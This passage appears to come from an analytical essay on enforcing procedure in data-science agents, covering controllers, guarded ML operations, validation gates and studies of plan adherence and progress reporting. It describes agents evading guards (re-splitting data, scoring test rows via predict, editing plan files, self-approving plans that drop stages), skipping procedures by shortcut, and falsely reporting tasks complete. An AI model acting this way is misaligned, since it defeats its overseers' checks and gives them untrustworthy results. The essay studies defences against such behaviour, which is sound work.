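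The system has two kinds of controller. An advisory controller acts before the model decides, and tells it which steps are currently out of reach. A blocking controller acts afterwards, and rejects a step whose prerequisites are missing. Shi and colleagues removed them in turn and measured how often the agent achieved the user's main goals when users departed from the procedure:

| Dataset | Both controllers | Advisory only | Neither |
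|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | 57.26% | 55.71% | 43.75% |
| STAR | 22.22% | 20.83% | 12.50% |
| SGD | 16.67% | 8.33% | 7.69% |

Most of the gain came from advice on the first two datasets and from blocking on SGD. These results are for older models with low success rates, and the score measures whether users got what they wanted, not whether the agent followed every rule. Still, they suggest that a controller should explain what is possible as well as refuse what is not. In the loan example, the agent recovered quickly because the refusal named the missing data check.

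FlowAgent's approach suits data science better than a single fixed path. Its graph only prevents an agent from starting a stage before its prerequisites are met, so an agent that finds a suspicious column while fitting models can return to the data check.

Some agent skills also require stages to happen in a fixed order, a pattern that Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) call workflow enforcement in *SoK*. In their example, a skill for programmers requires the agent to write tests first, then the program, and then to repeat until every test passes. They say the pattern reduces shortcuts and leaves a clear audit trail, but is rigid. They also warn that an attacker can defeat it by changing the rules, for instance through text that the agent reads.

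An instruction in a skill, such as "never skip the tests", is only part of a prompt and does not enforce the order of stages unless software checks it. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (2026) describes one solution, a compiler that turns a written procedure into steps that each transform an artefact, so that the program's structure determines what the agent might otherwise get wrong. The controller must also keep the plan where the agent cannot edit it, because an agent that can run code could otherwise open the plan file and mark the data check as done.

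### When the plan itself is wrong

The main objection is that a controller enforces a bad plan as strictly as a good one. Qi and colleagues raise it against systems in which a language model writes a plan and then follows it: "A wrong or incomplete plan is executed faithfully." It applies equally to plans that people write. If the lender's plan has no data check, the controller will move the agent on every time without a check of the recovery column. A wrong arrow can be worse than a missing stage, because the controller then blocks the correct action, whereas an agent without a controller might have ignored the mistake.

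Writing a plan as code can expose some errors early. Qiu and colleagues tracked 53 workflows that people wrote with help from an agent, and more than 90% passed a basic test within five rounds of dialogue. Some of the rest contained contradictory business rules, which the owner had to resolve before anyone could program them. But a credible plan can pass a basic test even if it lacks an important stage.

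Defenders of fixed plans reply that a fixed plan can still be replaced. In Wei's proposed design, each version of the plan stays unchanged while it is in force, and any change to its structure creates a new version, so the record shows which version governed each action. When a step fails, the system must first retry it and then attempt a local repair. It may ask for a new plan only if both fail, a rule meant to stop an agent from replanning endlessly. Wei has not built or tested the system, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

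Suppose the agent recognises the loan-length column as a leak only after fitting a model. It requests version 2 of the plan, which reopens the data check. The controller sets the model-fitting stage back to blocked, because the existing models used a column that may have to be removed. The controller should keep the original split, because a new random split would move some loans that the agent has already used for fitting into the test set.

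If the agent notices the problem only after the final assessment, version 2 must also record that the test loans are used up, and the lender needs fresh loans for a sound estimate.

Versions also help only after somebody has noticed the mistake, and they create a new way to skip a stage. An agent that may approve its own revisions can issue a version without the final assessment and then satisfy the finish rule. Removing a mandatory stage from the plan has the same effect as waiving it, so it should require the same authority.

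## The case for checking each stage's results and blocking invalid operations

A controller that enforces only the order of stages will accept a worthless data check, as long as the agent does it at the right time. The third view instead lets the agent work as it likes within a stage and return to earlier stages, provided that its outputs pass certain checks and the software blocks operations that would make the result invalid. For example, the lender needs to know that the agent did not use the test loans to choose among its ten models, but does not need to know the order in which the agent tried the models.

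This view relies on two kinds of control. A guard tests a condition when the agent calls an operation, such as fitting a model. A gate checks what a stage has produced before the work may move on.

### Eight operations and four rules

Roth has designed a set of guards for predictive modelling and built them into a library for Python and R. Roth calls the design a grammar because it consists of a few operations and rules for combining them.

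| Operation | What it does |
|---|---|
| `split` | divides the table into training, validation and test rows |
| `cv` | sets up cross-validation, in which parts of the training data take turns as validation data |
| `prepare` | fills gaps, rescales columns and turns categories into numbers |
| `fit` | trains a model |
| `predict` | applies a model to new rows |
| `evaluate` | measures a model on validation data, as often as the user likes |
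| `explain` | shows which columns influence a model most |
| `assess` | measures a model on the test data, once |

Most libraries measure a model with a single operation. Roth separates `evaluate` from `assess`, a distinction that the philosopher Michael Scriven drew for education in 1967. Formative evaluation helps improve something still in development, and summative evaluation judges the finished product. An agent can learn from the result of `evaluate` and try again, but the result of `assess` is final.

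Four rules, which Roth calls hard constraints, govern the operations:

1. The agent may assess only once on each test set.
2. Preparation must come after the split, and must be separate for each round of cross-validation.
3. Each operation accepts only the right kind of input. For example, `evaluate` needs a fitted model, and `fit` does not accept test rows.
4. `fit` accepts only data that has gone through `split`.

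To enforce these rules, `split` computes a fingerprint from the contents of each part of the data and records it in a register as training, validation or test data. All other operations except `predict` and `explain` look up the fingerprint before they run. After an assessment, the register marks the test set as used.

A short program for the loan example could look like this, with "rf" standing for random forest, a common type of model:

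```
s = ml.split(loans, target="default", seed=42)

for name in ["logistic", "rf"]:
    model = ml.fit(s.train, "default", algorithm=name, seed=42)
    print(name, ml.evaluate(model, s.valid))

best  = ml.fit(s.dev, "default", algorithm="rf", seed=42)
final = ml.assess(best, test=s.test)
```

The loop compares two models on the validation loans. The agent then fits the better one again on `s.dev`, which joins the training and validation loans, and assesses it on the test loans. The software would refuse each of these calls:

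| Call | Reason for the refusal |
|---|---|
| `ml.fit(loans, "default")` | The table has not gone through `split` |
| `ml.prepare(loans, target="default")` | The table has not gone through `split` |
| `ml.fit(s.test, "default")` | A model may not learn from the test loans |
| `ml.evaluate(model, s.test)` | Only `assess` may measure a model on the test loans |
| `ml.assess(model, test=s.test)`, after the program above | The program has already used the test loans, and a different model makes no difference |

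Choosing a model by its test score is a mistake that raises no error in ordinary Python. Here it causes an error message, which the agent receives as its next observation and can act on. The rules also put the steps in a sensible order without a written plan, because `fit` needs the output of `split` and `assess` needs a fitted model. The agent can fit and evaluate any number of models between the split and the assessment.

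### How much the rules prevent

In the companion study of 2,047 datasets, Roth ran a correct procedure and a faulty one on the same data and compared their AUCs. The table shows the average increase in AUC from some of the mistakes.

| Mistake | Average rise in AUC |
|---|---|
| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | 0.045 |
| Choosing the best of ten configurations by test score | 0.040 |
| Replacing categories with outcome averages from all rows | 0.021 |
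| Using the test rows to decide when to stop training | 0.008 |
| Rescaling columns before the split | 0.000 |

The second rule therefore prevents almost nothing when the preparation is simple rescaling. Roth keeps it because it takes no extra work, but it matters more when preparation uses the outcomes. For instance, an agent might replace each borrower's town with the town's default rate. If it computes those rates from all 20,000 loans, the outcomes of the test loans end up in a column that the model learns from.

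Choosing a model by its test score tends to inflate that score more as the agent compares more models. Roth found no average inflation with two configurations, 0.022 with five and 0.044 with 19. An agent that tries only a couple of models could easily conclude that the practice is harmless.

Roth also estimated that luck accounts for about 90% of the gain from choosing among ten configurations on datasets of around 1,900 rows, the median size, but only 10% at 10,000 rows, where most of the gain came from picking a better model. This assumes that differences between random seeds are pure luck, which the study did not test. A lender with 20,000 loans still needs the rule, because the luck in a test score depends on the size of the test set, which is only 1,000 loans.

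These effects are much smaller than the damage from columns in the Bondora loan data that were recorded after the outcome, and Roth's rules don't stop an agent from using such columns.

### What the guards let through

Roth acknowledges that the software cannot detect a problem that is in the table before the split. If the loan table contains the recovery payments, `split` copies that column into every part of the data, and all later calls are valid. The same is true if the agent derives a column from the outcomes before splitting the table.

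An agent can also get round the limit of one assessment by splitting the same table again with a different seed. The new test set has a new fingerprint, so the software allows another assessment, even in the same session. Restarting the session also clears the register. Repeated splitting could bring back the problem of the luckiest model. If the agent makes ten random splits of the 20,000 loans, any two test sets of 1,000 share only about 50 loans on average, so their scores are nearly independent. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the best of the ten scores would again be about 81.9%.

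An agent can also get around the guards through `predict`, which accepts any data at any time. It can repeatedly obtain predictions for the test loans, compare them with the recorded outcomes and calculate the accuracy itself. Alternatively, it can switch the guards off with a setting, although this leaves a visible line in the code, or use another library. These risks are worth taking seriously because *SemPipes*, a 2026 paper on modelling pipelines, reports leakage in several pipelines that agents had written.

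The guards therefore protect well against accidents but poorly against an agent that can run any code and is looking for a higher score. The lender would be better protected if it kept the test loans where the agent cannot read them and ran the assessment with its own software.

Roth limits the formal guarantee to work that uses only the eight operations, in one session, with one split and no manual changes to the columns beforehand. Even then, the score can be too high if the agent chooses the wrong split. For example, a lender will use its model on future applicants, so the most recent loans make a better test set than a random sample. Roth's library has a separate operation for splitting by time but does not require it, because choosing the right split takes knowledge of the subject. On 14 datasets with genuine dates, random splitting raised the AUC by 0.023 on average.

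Another weakness is that the software counts repeated evaluations on the validation data but never blocks them. An agent that evaluates 500 configurations will probably choose one that scored well partly by luck on the validation loans. The final assessment still gives a sound estimate of the chosen model's performance, but the agent may have passed over a better model.

The guards also don't require a data check or a report, since neither is among the eight operations. The library has optional functions for inspecting data, but an agent can ignore them, and it can stop after `evaluate` without running `assess`. To make these stages mandatory, the lender would still need a finish rule like the one in the previous section.

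It is also unknown whether the grammar reduces mistakes in practice. Roth, who develops the library, proposes comparing leakage in code written by two groups of 25 people, one using the library and the other using scikit-learn. If there is no difference, Roth writes, the design is "correct but practically inert". A similar experiment with agents would be easy to run and more relevant here.

### A file exists, the code ran, the work was sound

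Gates can catch some of what guards miss because they examine a stage's outputs. How much a gate proves depends on what it checks. The table shows three levels of gate for the data check in the loan example.

| What the check shows | How it could work for the loans | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A file exists | The agent has saved a list of usable columns | The list may include the recovery payments |
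| The code ran | The script that made the list finished without an error | The script may have looked only for missing values |
| The work was sound | Every listed column was known when the borrower applied | Whoever judges this may be mistaken |

*Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation* (2026) similarly distinguishes between a workflow that functions, evidence that others can inspect, and validation for a particular use.

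Some systems don't even check that a file exists. *StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) criticises workflow tools such as LangGraph for controlling the movement between stages while leaving the agent to report that a stage is complete. Its system keeps one progress record that the agent can write to and another that only the controller can write to. The controller updates its record after a separate program has inspected the files on disk. If anything is missing, the agent gets a list of the missing items and tries again. After a fixed number of attempts, the run stops and counts as a failure.

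Huang and colleagues compared four set-ups on a security audit. The agent had to convert a program's compiled files back into readable code and study that code to find a hidden flaw in the login system.

| Set-up | Files converted | Files analysed | Flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long prompt | 6 | 6 | no |
| LangGraph | 0 | 0 | no |
| LangGraph with gates between stages, but completion on the agent's word | 25,232 | 19 | no |
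| StateGate | 178 | 178 | yes |

In the third set-up, the agent produced a huge number of files, including the one with the flaw, but analysed fewer than one in a thousand. A count of files can therefore be very misleading. StateGate required evidence that the agent had used the files in the next step. This was a single task, so the result illustrates the problem but does not show how often StateGate would succeed elsewhere.

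Huang and colleagues also prove that the agent's compliance with programmed checks does not depend on the length of its prompt. The proof assumes that the checks are reliable, and it covers only requirements that a program can check. They give four conditions for turning an instruction into such a check:

- A program can decide whether the agent has met the requirement.
- The work leaves evidence in a file.
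- The requirement matters beyond a single stage.
- Removing the instruction from the prompt would not remove information that the agent needs.

For the loans, software could check that the agent gave a reason for keeping or dropping every column by comparing its list of reasons with the columns in the table, but it could not check whether the reasons were good. Huang and colleagues accept this limit and say that an agent forced to read the right code may still misunderstand it.

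*Agentomics-ML* (Martinek, Gariboldi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that builds models from genetic data in fixed steps. It explores the data, chooses a data representation and model type, writes training and prediction scripts, and trains the model. When the agent submits the prediction script, the system runs it on dummy data to check that it works and that its output has the right format. The agent cannot move on until the script passes.

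The system produced a working model in 28 of 30 runs on six datasets. AIDE, an agent that used the same language model, GPT-4.1, succeeded in 10% of its runs. This compares whole systems, so it does not show how much the checks contributed. Newer language models also write working code more reliably. The successor system, *Agentomics*, has outperformed the best models built by people on 11 of 20 biomedical datasets. According to *DrugSAGE* (2026), Agentomics now treats the data split as a separate step.

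The programmed checks apply only to files. When the agent explores the data or chooses a design, it can submit text instead, and it can proceed even if the text is poor. As in the loan example, the data check is therefore the hardest stage to write a useful test for. Martinek and colleagues protect the final assessment well, because the system withholds the test data from the agent during development and runs only the finished prediction script on them. This closes the gaps that a new split and an unguarded `predict` leave in Roth's design.

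### EvoML's gates

*Validation-Gated ML Pipeline Synthesis with Expert-Grounded Self-Evolving Skills* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoML, a system that also tries to check soundness. EvoML builds models, mainly for medical images, with three agents that all use GPT-5.5. The Executor does the work, the Orchestrator decides whether the Executor may continue, and the Curator improves the system's instructions after each run. The instructions draw on nnU-Net, an established procedure for medical images that adapts the settings to each dataset.

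The work has four phases: understanding the task, planning, training, and processing the results. A gate at the end of each phase applies three kinds of check:

- Structural checks test whether the expected files exist and have the right format.
- Execution checks test whether each process finished properly.
- Semantic checks test whether the outputs suit the task.

Ordinary software carries out the structural and execution checks. The Orchestrator, a language model, makes the semantic checks by comparing the outputs with written expert knowledge. If A is the set of outputs and c₁, …, cₙ are the criteria for the phase, each with the value 1 if A meets it and 0 if not, the gate passes only when

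c₁(A) = c₂(A) = … = cₙ(A) = 1.

If even one criterion fails, the work stops and the Orchestrator sends the Executor a list of the failed criteria with a short explanation of each, so that the Executor can repair the fault without starting again. When the Executor reaches the retry limit, the system tries a fallback, a minimal version of the phase without any optimisation. If the fallback fails the same gate, the run ends. In the published experiments, the system never needed the fallback.

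Zhao and colleagues give an example from the planning phase, in which the Executor prepares CT scans as if they were MRI scans. MRI has no fixed scale of brightness, so a common method is to adjust each scan by its own average and spread:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation.

CT has a fixed scale, on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. The usual treatment is to clip the values, replacing extreme ones with a fixed minimum or maximum. The MRI method, which subtracts each scan's mean and divides by its standard deviation, removes this common scale, so the model receives different numbers for the same tissue. Liver tissue, for example, has a value of about 60 in any CT scan. The MRI method changes this to 0.65 in a scan with a mean of −200 and a standard deviation of 400, but to 1.12 in a scan with more air, a mean of −500 and a standard deviation of 500.

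The scripts run without an error and save files in the right format, so the structural and execution checks pass. The semantic check fails when the Orchestrator compares the method with the reference for CT. The Executor receives an explanation of the failure, prepares the scans again, this time with clipping, and passes the gate. Without the semantic check, the system would have trained a model on badly prepared scans, and the only symptom would have been a worse result.

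### How well the gates worked

Zhao and colleagues compared EvoML with three other modelling agents and the coding tools Codex and Claude Code on eight medical datasets, with three runs per dataset. They measured automation by dividing the work into five milestones. A system lost a third of a milestone's credit each time a person had to help, and all of it if the milestone was never finished. Only EvoML got full marks on every dataset, and it also produced the best models on all eight.

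EvoML's better models can't be due to the gates alone, because they trained for about 60 hours on a typical task, while its rivals' models trained for about 10. Zhao and colleagues also compared EvoML with leading human solutions on seven of the datasets. It scored higher on three and lower on four, with the largest gap in outlining organs on the BTCV dataset (0.837 against 0.921).

The tests with parts removed are more informative. The table shows model quality for two of the harder datasets, on scales where 1 is perfect.

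| Dataset | Full EvoML | Without gates | Without nnU-Net procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE22 (outlining abdominal organs) | 0.920 | 0.742 | 0.715 |
| FastMRI (reconstructing MRI scans) | 0.950 | 0.712 | 0.797 |

Removing the gates badly hurt quality on these datasets but made almost no difference on the easiest one, organ classification. Automation also fell, to 0.60 on FastMRI and 0.53 on a brain-scan denoising dataset. Good procedures mattered about as much as the gates, which suggests that rejecting bad work is not enough if the agent doesn't know how to do better.

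Zhao and colleagues removed all the gates at once, along with the automatic retries that depend on them, so the results do not show how much the semantic check contributed. Some of the benefit may have come from detecting missing files and crashed scripts, which ordinary software can do.

### Can an error still get through?

Zhao and colleagues write that because each phase uses only outputs that have passed every earlier gate, "error propagation is structurally precluded". This is true only of errors that the programmed checks cover. For example, if a required file is missing, the next phase cannot start. But a language model judges whether the work is sound, and if it wrongly passes an output, the next phase uses that output as if it were correct. In their conclusion, Zhao and colleagues more accurately say only that EvoML "limits" the spread of errors.

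Retries can make this problem worse. Suppose that half of the Executor's attempts at a phase are unsound, and that the semantic check misses one unsound attempt in ten but never rejects a sound one. The chance that the first attempt is unsound and passes is 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%. If the Executor keeps trying until an attempt passes, with the same odds each time, the chance that the accepted output is unsound is

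0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50) ≈ 9%.

The Orchestrator's explanations should make later attempts better than the first, so the real figure could be lower. But the Executor and the Orchestrator use the same language model, so if it misunderstands a type of data, it may make a mistake as the Executor and approve it as the Orchestrator. Zhao and colleagues repeated three of the tests with Claude Opus 4.7 and got similar results, but they changed the model for the whole system, so they did not test whether a different model would be a better judge.

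A wrong approval can also affect later runs. After each run, the Curator looks for the instructions that caused the most retries and proposes an improvement, often a script that eventually worked. EvoML adopts the change if it passes the same gate on the same data. This cut retries from 27 to 13 over seven datasets. But if the gate has approved an unsound script, the system may save it and reuse it on later datasets.

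Planting errors and counting how many a semantic check catches would show how reliable it is. Huang and colleagues do something similar with StateGate's programmed checks, using software that damages sample outputs to expose any gate that never reports a failure. Zhao and colleagues do not report such a test for EvoML's semantic checks, so the number of errors those checks miss is unknown.

For the lender, the answer probably depends on the column. A language model that reads the list of usable columns should recognise that a recovery payment comes after a default. It would have much more trouble with the misleading loan-length column in the American small-business data, unless the written reference explained how the lender recorded it.

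## Does a written plan keep an agent from skipping steps?

The easiest way to get an agent to complete all six stages is to list them in its prompt. If agents reliably followed such a list, the lender would not need a controller. Three experiments from 2026 measured how well agents follow a written procedure, and what changes when software takes over part of the job. The agents ran purchasing projects, followed business procedures and served customers, but did not build predictive models, so the results apply to the loan example only by analogy.

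The results also depend on what counts as evidence that a step took place. An agent's statement that it has checked the data is a self-report. A receipt is evidence that the execution produces, such as a log entry from the program that ran the agent's code.

### Showing, telling and blocking

Zhang and colleagues gave agents a plan for a purchasing project, with steps such as asking suppliers for quotations and placing the main order. Over 44 turns, a simulated user asked for the steps out of order and changed the plan halfway through. Every run contained the same traps: the user twice asked for a step whose prerequisites were missing, and twice brought up a finished step that the agent should not repeat. The user also asked about a cancelled step, and once gave a genuine instruction to redo a finished one.

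Each step was marked to do, blocked, done or cancelled. A step was marked done only on a receipt with two codes: a completion code that identified the step, and a work-order number that was new for each request and distinguished new work from a repeat of an old receipt. If the agent merely wrote that it had finished a step, the status did not change.

The researchers kept the plan, the model and the requests the same and varied how strongly the statuses acted on the agent:

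- Transcript: the agent saw only the plan and the conversation so far.
- Checklist: an accurate list of all steps and their statuses followed every message from the user.
- Directive: software worked out which step the user meant and added one instruction, for instance that the step was already done and the agent should not redo it.
- Enforcement: the agent received the same directive, and software also refused to record a step that was blocked, cancelled or already done.

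A run counted as a strict success only if the agent carried out every permitted request exactly once, including the genuine redo, and did nothing else. The table shows the share of strict successes for the open model Qwen3-235B, with ten-step plans and 128 runs per condition. The last column shows results for a version of the model that reasoned in writing before each reply.

| Condition | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
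|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| Checklist | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Directive | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Enforcement | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Without reasoning, the agent failed in nearly half the runs, even when given the correct status of every step. In one reply, it wrote that the checklist marked a step as done, then repeated the step.

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues replayed 248 moments at which the user had brought up a finished step. The agent repeated the step in 21% of its replies when it had only the transcript, 10% with a checklist and 1% with a directive. In most of the repeats the researchers examined, the agent confirmed that the prerequisites were complete but never mentioned that the step itself was done. The checklist made no difference, however, when the researchers put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation.

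Agents did better when the plan told them to record each status in their own ledger. Their strict success reached 0.70, compared with 0.55 for the accurate checklist, even though nobody verified the ledger. The researchers suggest that writing a status down influences the agent more than reading it. This supports letting a data-science agent keep notes on its progress, but the notes are still a self-report, and agents with a ledger still repeated finished steps.

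The advantage of enforcement over directives is less certain than it appears in the table. The strict score counted a valid pair of codes as an execution even if the agent cited them while declining the request. Under a more lenient score that ignored such citations, the difference was not statistically significant for this model.

The receipts also have a weakness. In the main experiment, the agent carried out a step by writing a line with the two codes, so it produced its own evidence and did no real work. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with tools that stamped the work-order number into a file. Over 50 runs per condition, strict success was 0.34, 0.62, 0.96 and 0.98, in the same order as before. This version is closer to what a lender would need because the tool produced the receipt.

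Refusals also led to misleading self-reports. In one set of runs with a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, the software refused to record 86 steps, and in 70 of those cases the agent's reply implied the work was complete. The agent learned of the refusal only in the next turn. When the software told it within the same turn, none of its 89 replies after a refusal was misleading. A controller that blocks the final assessment should tell the agent so before the agent writes to the lender.

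### When blocking helps and when it does harm

Zhang and colleagues also built a gate from an airline's written policy and tested it on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. The gate raised the share of tasks that Qwen3-235B completed correctly from 39% to 54%. The share of runs with wrongful booking changes fell from 54% to 35%, and the remaining wrongful changes broke none of the gate's rules. Showing the agent the relevant information without blocking any changes was enough to raise correct completions to 52%. The gate made no difference to Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely attempted a forbidden change.

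Blocking lowered scores on PM-Bench, which tests whether an agent remembers to carry out an intention at the right moment. The agent has to recognise that moment from free text. A record of completed steps cannot show whether the moment has come, so the gate relied on a language model's judgement. With Qwen3-235B, the agent scored 0.77 when shown the record and between 0.70 and 0.72 with the gates. With Qwen3.6-35B, it scored 0.55 with a gate that enforced the judgement, compared with 0.63 from the transcript alone. That gate refused about 22 choices per run, 17 of which were correct.

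Even in the purchasing projects, the gates relied on a language model for one judgement, matching each request to a step. It made no mistakes with the original wording. When the researchers had another model rephrase the requests, the matching model still got 97.7% of them right, but strict success fell from 0.92 to 0.58 with directives and from 1.00 to 0.78 with enforcement. It did not fall in the runs with only a transcript or a checklist. In one typical error, the software matched "the major equipment acquisition" to a different equipment step and reported that the step was already done, so the agent skipped it.

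A small error rate can do this much damage because each run contained 19 requests of this kind. If the errors were independent, a run would escape all of them with probability

0.977¹⁹ ≈ 0.64.

A controller that has to recognise stages in arbitrary Python code, without a named tool for each, would face the same difficulty.

Wrong statuses in the gate's record are equally damaging. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately introduced an average of about two errors per run, strict success fell from 0.98 to 0.41. A single step falsely marked as done was enough to make a run fail, because the agent never got to do it.

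### Releasing one step at a time

A controller can also stop an agent from jumping ahead by hiding later steps. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) compared two ways of giving an agent the same procedure. One put the whole procedure in the prompt. In the other, a server released each step only after the agent had reported an output for the previous one. The researchers ran 15,475 trials with 13 business procedures, such as classifying dangerous goods and detecting referral fraud. They used four open models, ranging from the small Ministral 3 8B to Kimi K2.5, the most capable. Both versions used precise wording, with terms such as MUST and the exact tool name for each step.

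Adherence is how closely the steps an agent carries out match the required procedure. Schabert and Peters measured it from logs of the agent's tool calls and counted a trial as adherent if the agent had called at least half of the expected tools. The table covers 12 of the 13 procedures, because the 13th had too many branches for this measure. The last two columns show the change, in percentage points, when the server released one step at a time.

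| Model | Adherence, whole procedure in prompt | Adherence, one step at a time | Change in correct answers from adherent trials | Change in all correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 95% | +6.5 | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | +0.4 | −2.5 |
| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | −2.9 | −4.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | −1.7 | −3.8 |

The small model benefited most because it had trouble reconstructing the procedure from a long prompt. Its rate of correct answers reached by the procedure rose 6.5 points, but about two-thirds of that gain came from answers it had previously reached by a shortcut. Its overall accuracy rose 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. The three more capable models lost accuracy overall, which the researchers attribute to the loss of shortcuts that had often given the right answer.

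Such shortcuts were common in one procedure, which requires checks on business customers. With the whole procedure in the prompt, Kimi gave 71 correct answers in 90 trials, but it had not followed the procedure in 34 of those 71. The other models reached between 31% and 49% of their correct answers without following it. When Kimi received the steps one at a time, it gave 54 correct answers and had followed the procedure for all of them. Across all 12 procedures, giving the steps one at a time reduced the share of trials in which a model answered correctly without following the procedure from between 2.1% and 4.5%, depending on the model, to about 0.3%.

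The choice between 71 and 54 correct answers depends on what the organisation needs. A bank that must verify its business customers cannot prove that it did so with a correct guess. In the loan example, an agent could correctly guess that its model is about 80% accurate, but the lender would still have no estimate from the test loans.

An agent that skips a step can also score higher because the task is faulty. Schabert and Peters excluded a warehouse procedure because its barcode tool's output conflicted with the benchmark's answers in 62 of 150 cases. In an earlier test with DeepSeek V3.2, the agent given the whole procedure in its prompt scored 57% by reading the barcode result from an input column instead of using the tool. The agent given one step at a time used the tool as instructed and scored 45%.

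Hiding later steps hurts performance when the procedure branches, because the agent can't see where a choice leads. Averaged over the four models, correct answers from trials that followed the procedure fell by 21.6 points in video classification and 14.0 points in one version of the referral-fraud procedure. The method also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much, mainly because the system resent the growing conversation to the model at every step. The directives in the purchasing experiment didn't add this kind of cost, because they shortened the agent's replies, which saved at least as many tokens as the request matching used.

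### What the adherence score leaves out

The adherence figures look impressive, but the measure is lenient. If N is the set of tools that a task is expected to need and C is the set that the agent called, the score is

coverage = |C ∩ N| / |N|,

and a trial passes at 0.5. Suppose each of the six stages in the loan example had its own tool. An agent that defined the target, fitted models and wrote a report would score 3/6 and count as adherent, although it had skipped the data check, the split and the final assessment.

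The measure also ignores the order of the calls, the settings the agent used and whether it did anything with the results. An agent that assessed its model before splitting the data would still get full marks.

The conclusion depends on the threshold. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, adherence under step-by-step release fell from 87% to 84% for GLM and from 89% to 83% for Kimi, so the effect reversed for two of the four models. This stricter test is also flawed, because the benchmark does not list the tools each task requires, and a list based on successful runs favours whichever method produced those runs. The improvement for the small model held under every definition the researchers tried. For the capable models, the evidence does not show whether step-by-step release made the agents more complete or only made them less likely to ignore most of the procedure.

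The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of enforcement either. Agents that received one step at a time also got shorter instructions and some extra guidance on each step. The researchers had also corrected faults in the procedures beforehand, using records from step-by-step runs on the same set of tasks.

The server controlled what the agent could see by releasing the next step when the agent reported an output for the current one. An agent that reported a data check without doing one would still have received the next instruction, so whether this method prevents skipping depends partly on how truthfully agents report their progress.

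### Can an agent say how far it has got?

In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) found that 13 of the 17 widely used agent frameworks they examined normally let a signal from the model decide when the work stops. In one of their runs, an agent had to restore an excellent internet connection, which meant at least 200 megabits per second. It measured 27.5 and declared the task complete.

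The researchers first used the telecom tasks of τ²-bench to measure how often agents report their stage correctly. The agent had to end each message to the customer with one of four tags: needs information, ready to act, partly done or completed. Software determined the correct tag from the state of the customer's account and device before checking the agent's tag. It could not tell from that state whether the agent needed information or was ready to act, so it accepted either tag before the first action. The table shows the share of correct reports for four generations of OpenAI models.

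| Model | Before the first action | Partly done | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6-astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

The older models usually tagged the stage correctly at the start and end of a task but not in the middle, where most of their wrong tags named a stage they had already left. GPT-6-astra made no mistakes in the middle but failed to tag more than half of the completed tasks as complete. Two other recent models were also less accurate at the end than in the middle, though by a smaller margin. Claude Opus 5 was right 94.7% of the time in the middle and 63.6% at the end, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 74.1% and 63.8% of the time.

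The late errors of the newest models may partly reflect a different definition of "completed". Of GPT-6-astra's 70 wrong reports at the end, 60 came either after it had passed the customer to a human or before the customer had confirmed that the problem was gone. Wang and colleagues identified confirmations by keywords, so the split is approximate. This kind of error is safer for a lender, because an agent that waits for confirmation wastes some time, while one that declares a model finished too early may leave out the assessment.

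Output format had a larger effect than the choice of model. The table's figures for GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6-astra come from a second reading of their replies, because both models put tags inside JSON, which the program that read the tags did not accept. GPT-6-astra did this in every reply, so it scored 0% at all three points under the original rules. A controller that relied on these tags would have received no usable report from GPT-6-astra, even mid-task, where every tag inside the JSON was correct.

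Wang and colleagues then built StageIF, a test with fixed conversations that stop at chosen moments, so every model faces the same situation. It has 12 scenarios about scheduling and customer support, each with four points at which the agent should report and one at which it should act without reporting. GPT-6-astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash were not tested on StageIF. Of the first seven models tested, GPT-5.5 reported correctly in 34.5% of cases after the first of two actions, and the other six in 0% to 15.6%. Once the task was complete, the seven scored between 54.4% and 97.9%. Claude Opus 5, added later, reported correctly 98.8% of the time at the end, and its average over the earlier reporting points was only 6.8 percentage points lower.

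Most of these failures were omissions rather than false statements. In the middle of a task, the agents tended to leave out the tag or call the next tool instead of reporting. This suggests that the requirement to report competes with continuing the task. A reminder at the end of the prompt raised correct reporting by only 9.3 points at best.

The researchers asked six models a follow-up question after the models had wrongly reported a task as completed, and all 820 answers repeated the error.

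One StageIF experiment removed the tool for the unfinished step and told the agent that another system would do the work. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, perhaps because the agents took "completed" to mean that nothing was left for them to do. The lender creates the same situation if it keeps the test loans to itself and runs the final assessment with its own software. That software must then determine from its own record whether the job is finished.

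Wang and colleagues also compared ways of ending a task in a simulated environment. Agents completed 40.8% of tasks when the system stopped on the agent's tag or on a missing tag, and 53.8% when it stopped as soon as the agent made no tool call. They completed 81.1% when software checked the actual state and sent the agent a message to carry on. With the same check, completion fell to 40.8% if the message did not authorise the agent to fill gaps with default values. A correct record of what remains is therefore of limited use if the agent isn't told how to proceed.

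### Do stronger models make enforcement unnecessary?

Stronger models need less help to keep to a plan. In the purchasing experiment, when models worked from the transcript alone, Qwen3-235B succeeded more than twice as often with reasoning as without it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning succeeded in all 32 runs. DeepSeek also obeyed every directive not to carry out a step, while Qwen3.6-35B obeyed 85%.

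However, that perfect score depended on one sentence in the plan, which said that each step is performed once. Without it, DeepSeek succeeded in only 16 of the same 32 runs because it treated a new request for a finished step as a new order, which was a reasonable reading of an incomplete plan. A capable data-science agent could make the same mistake if the lender's plan asks for an assessment on the test loans but does not limit it to one.

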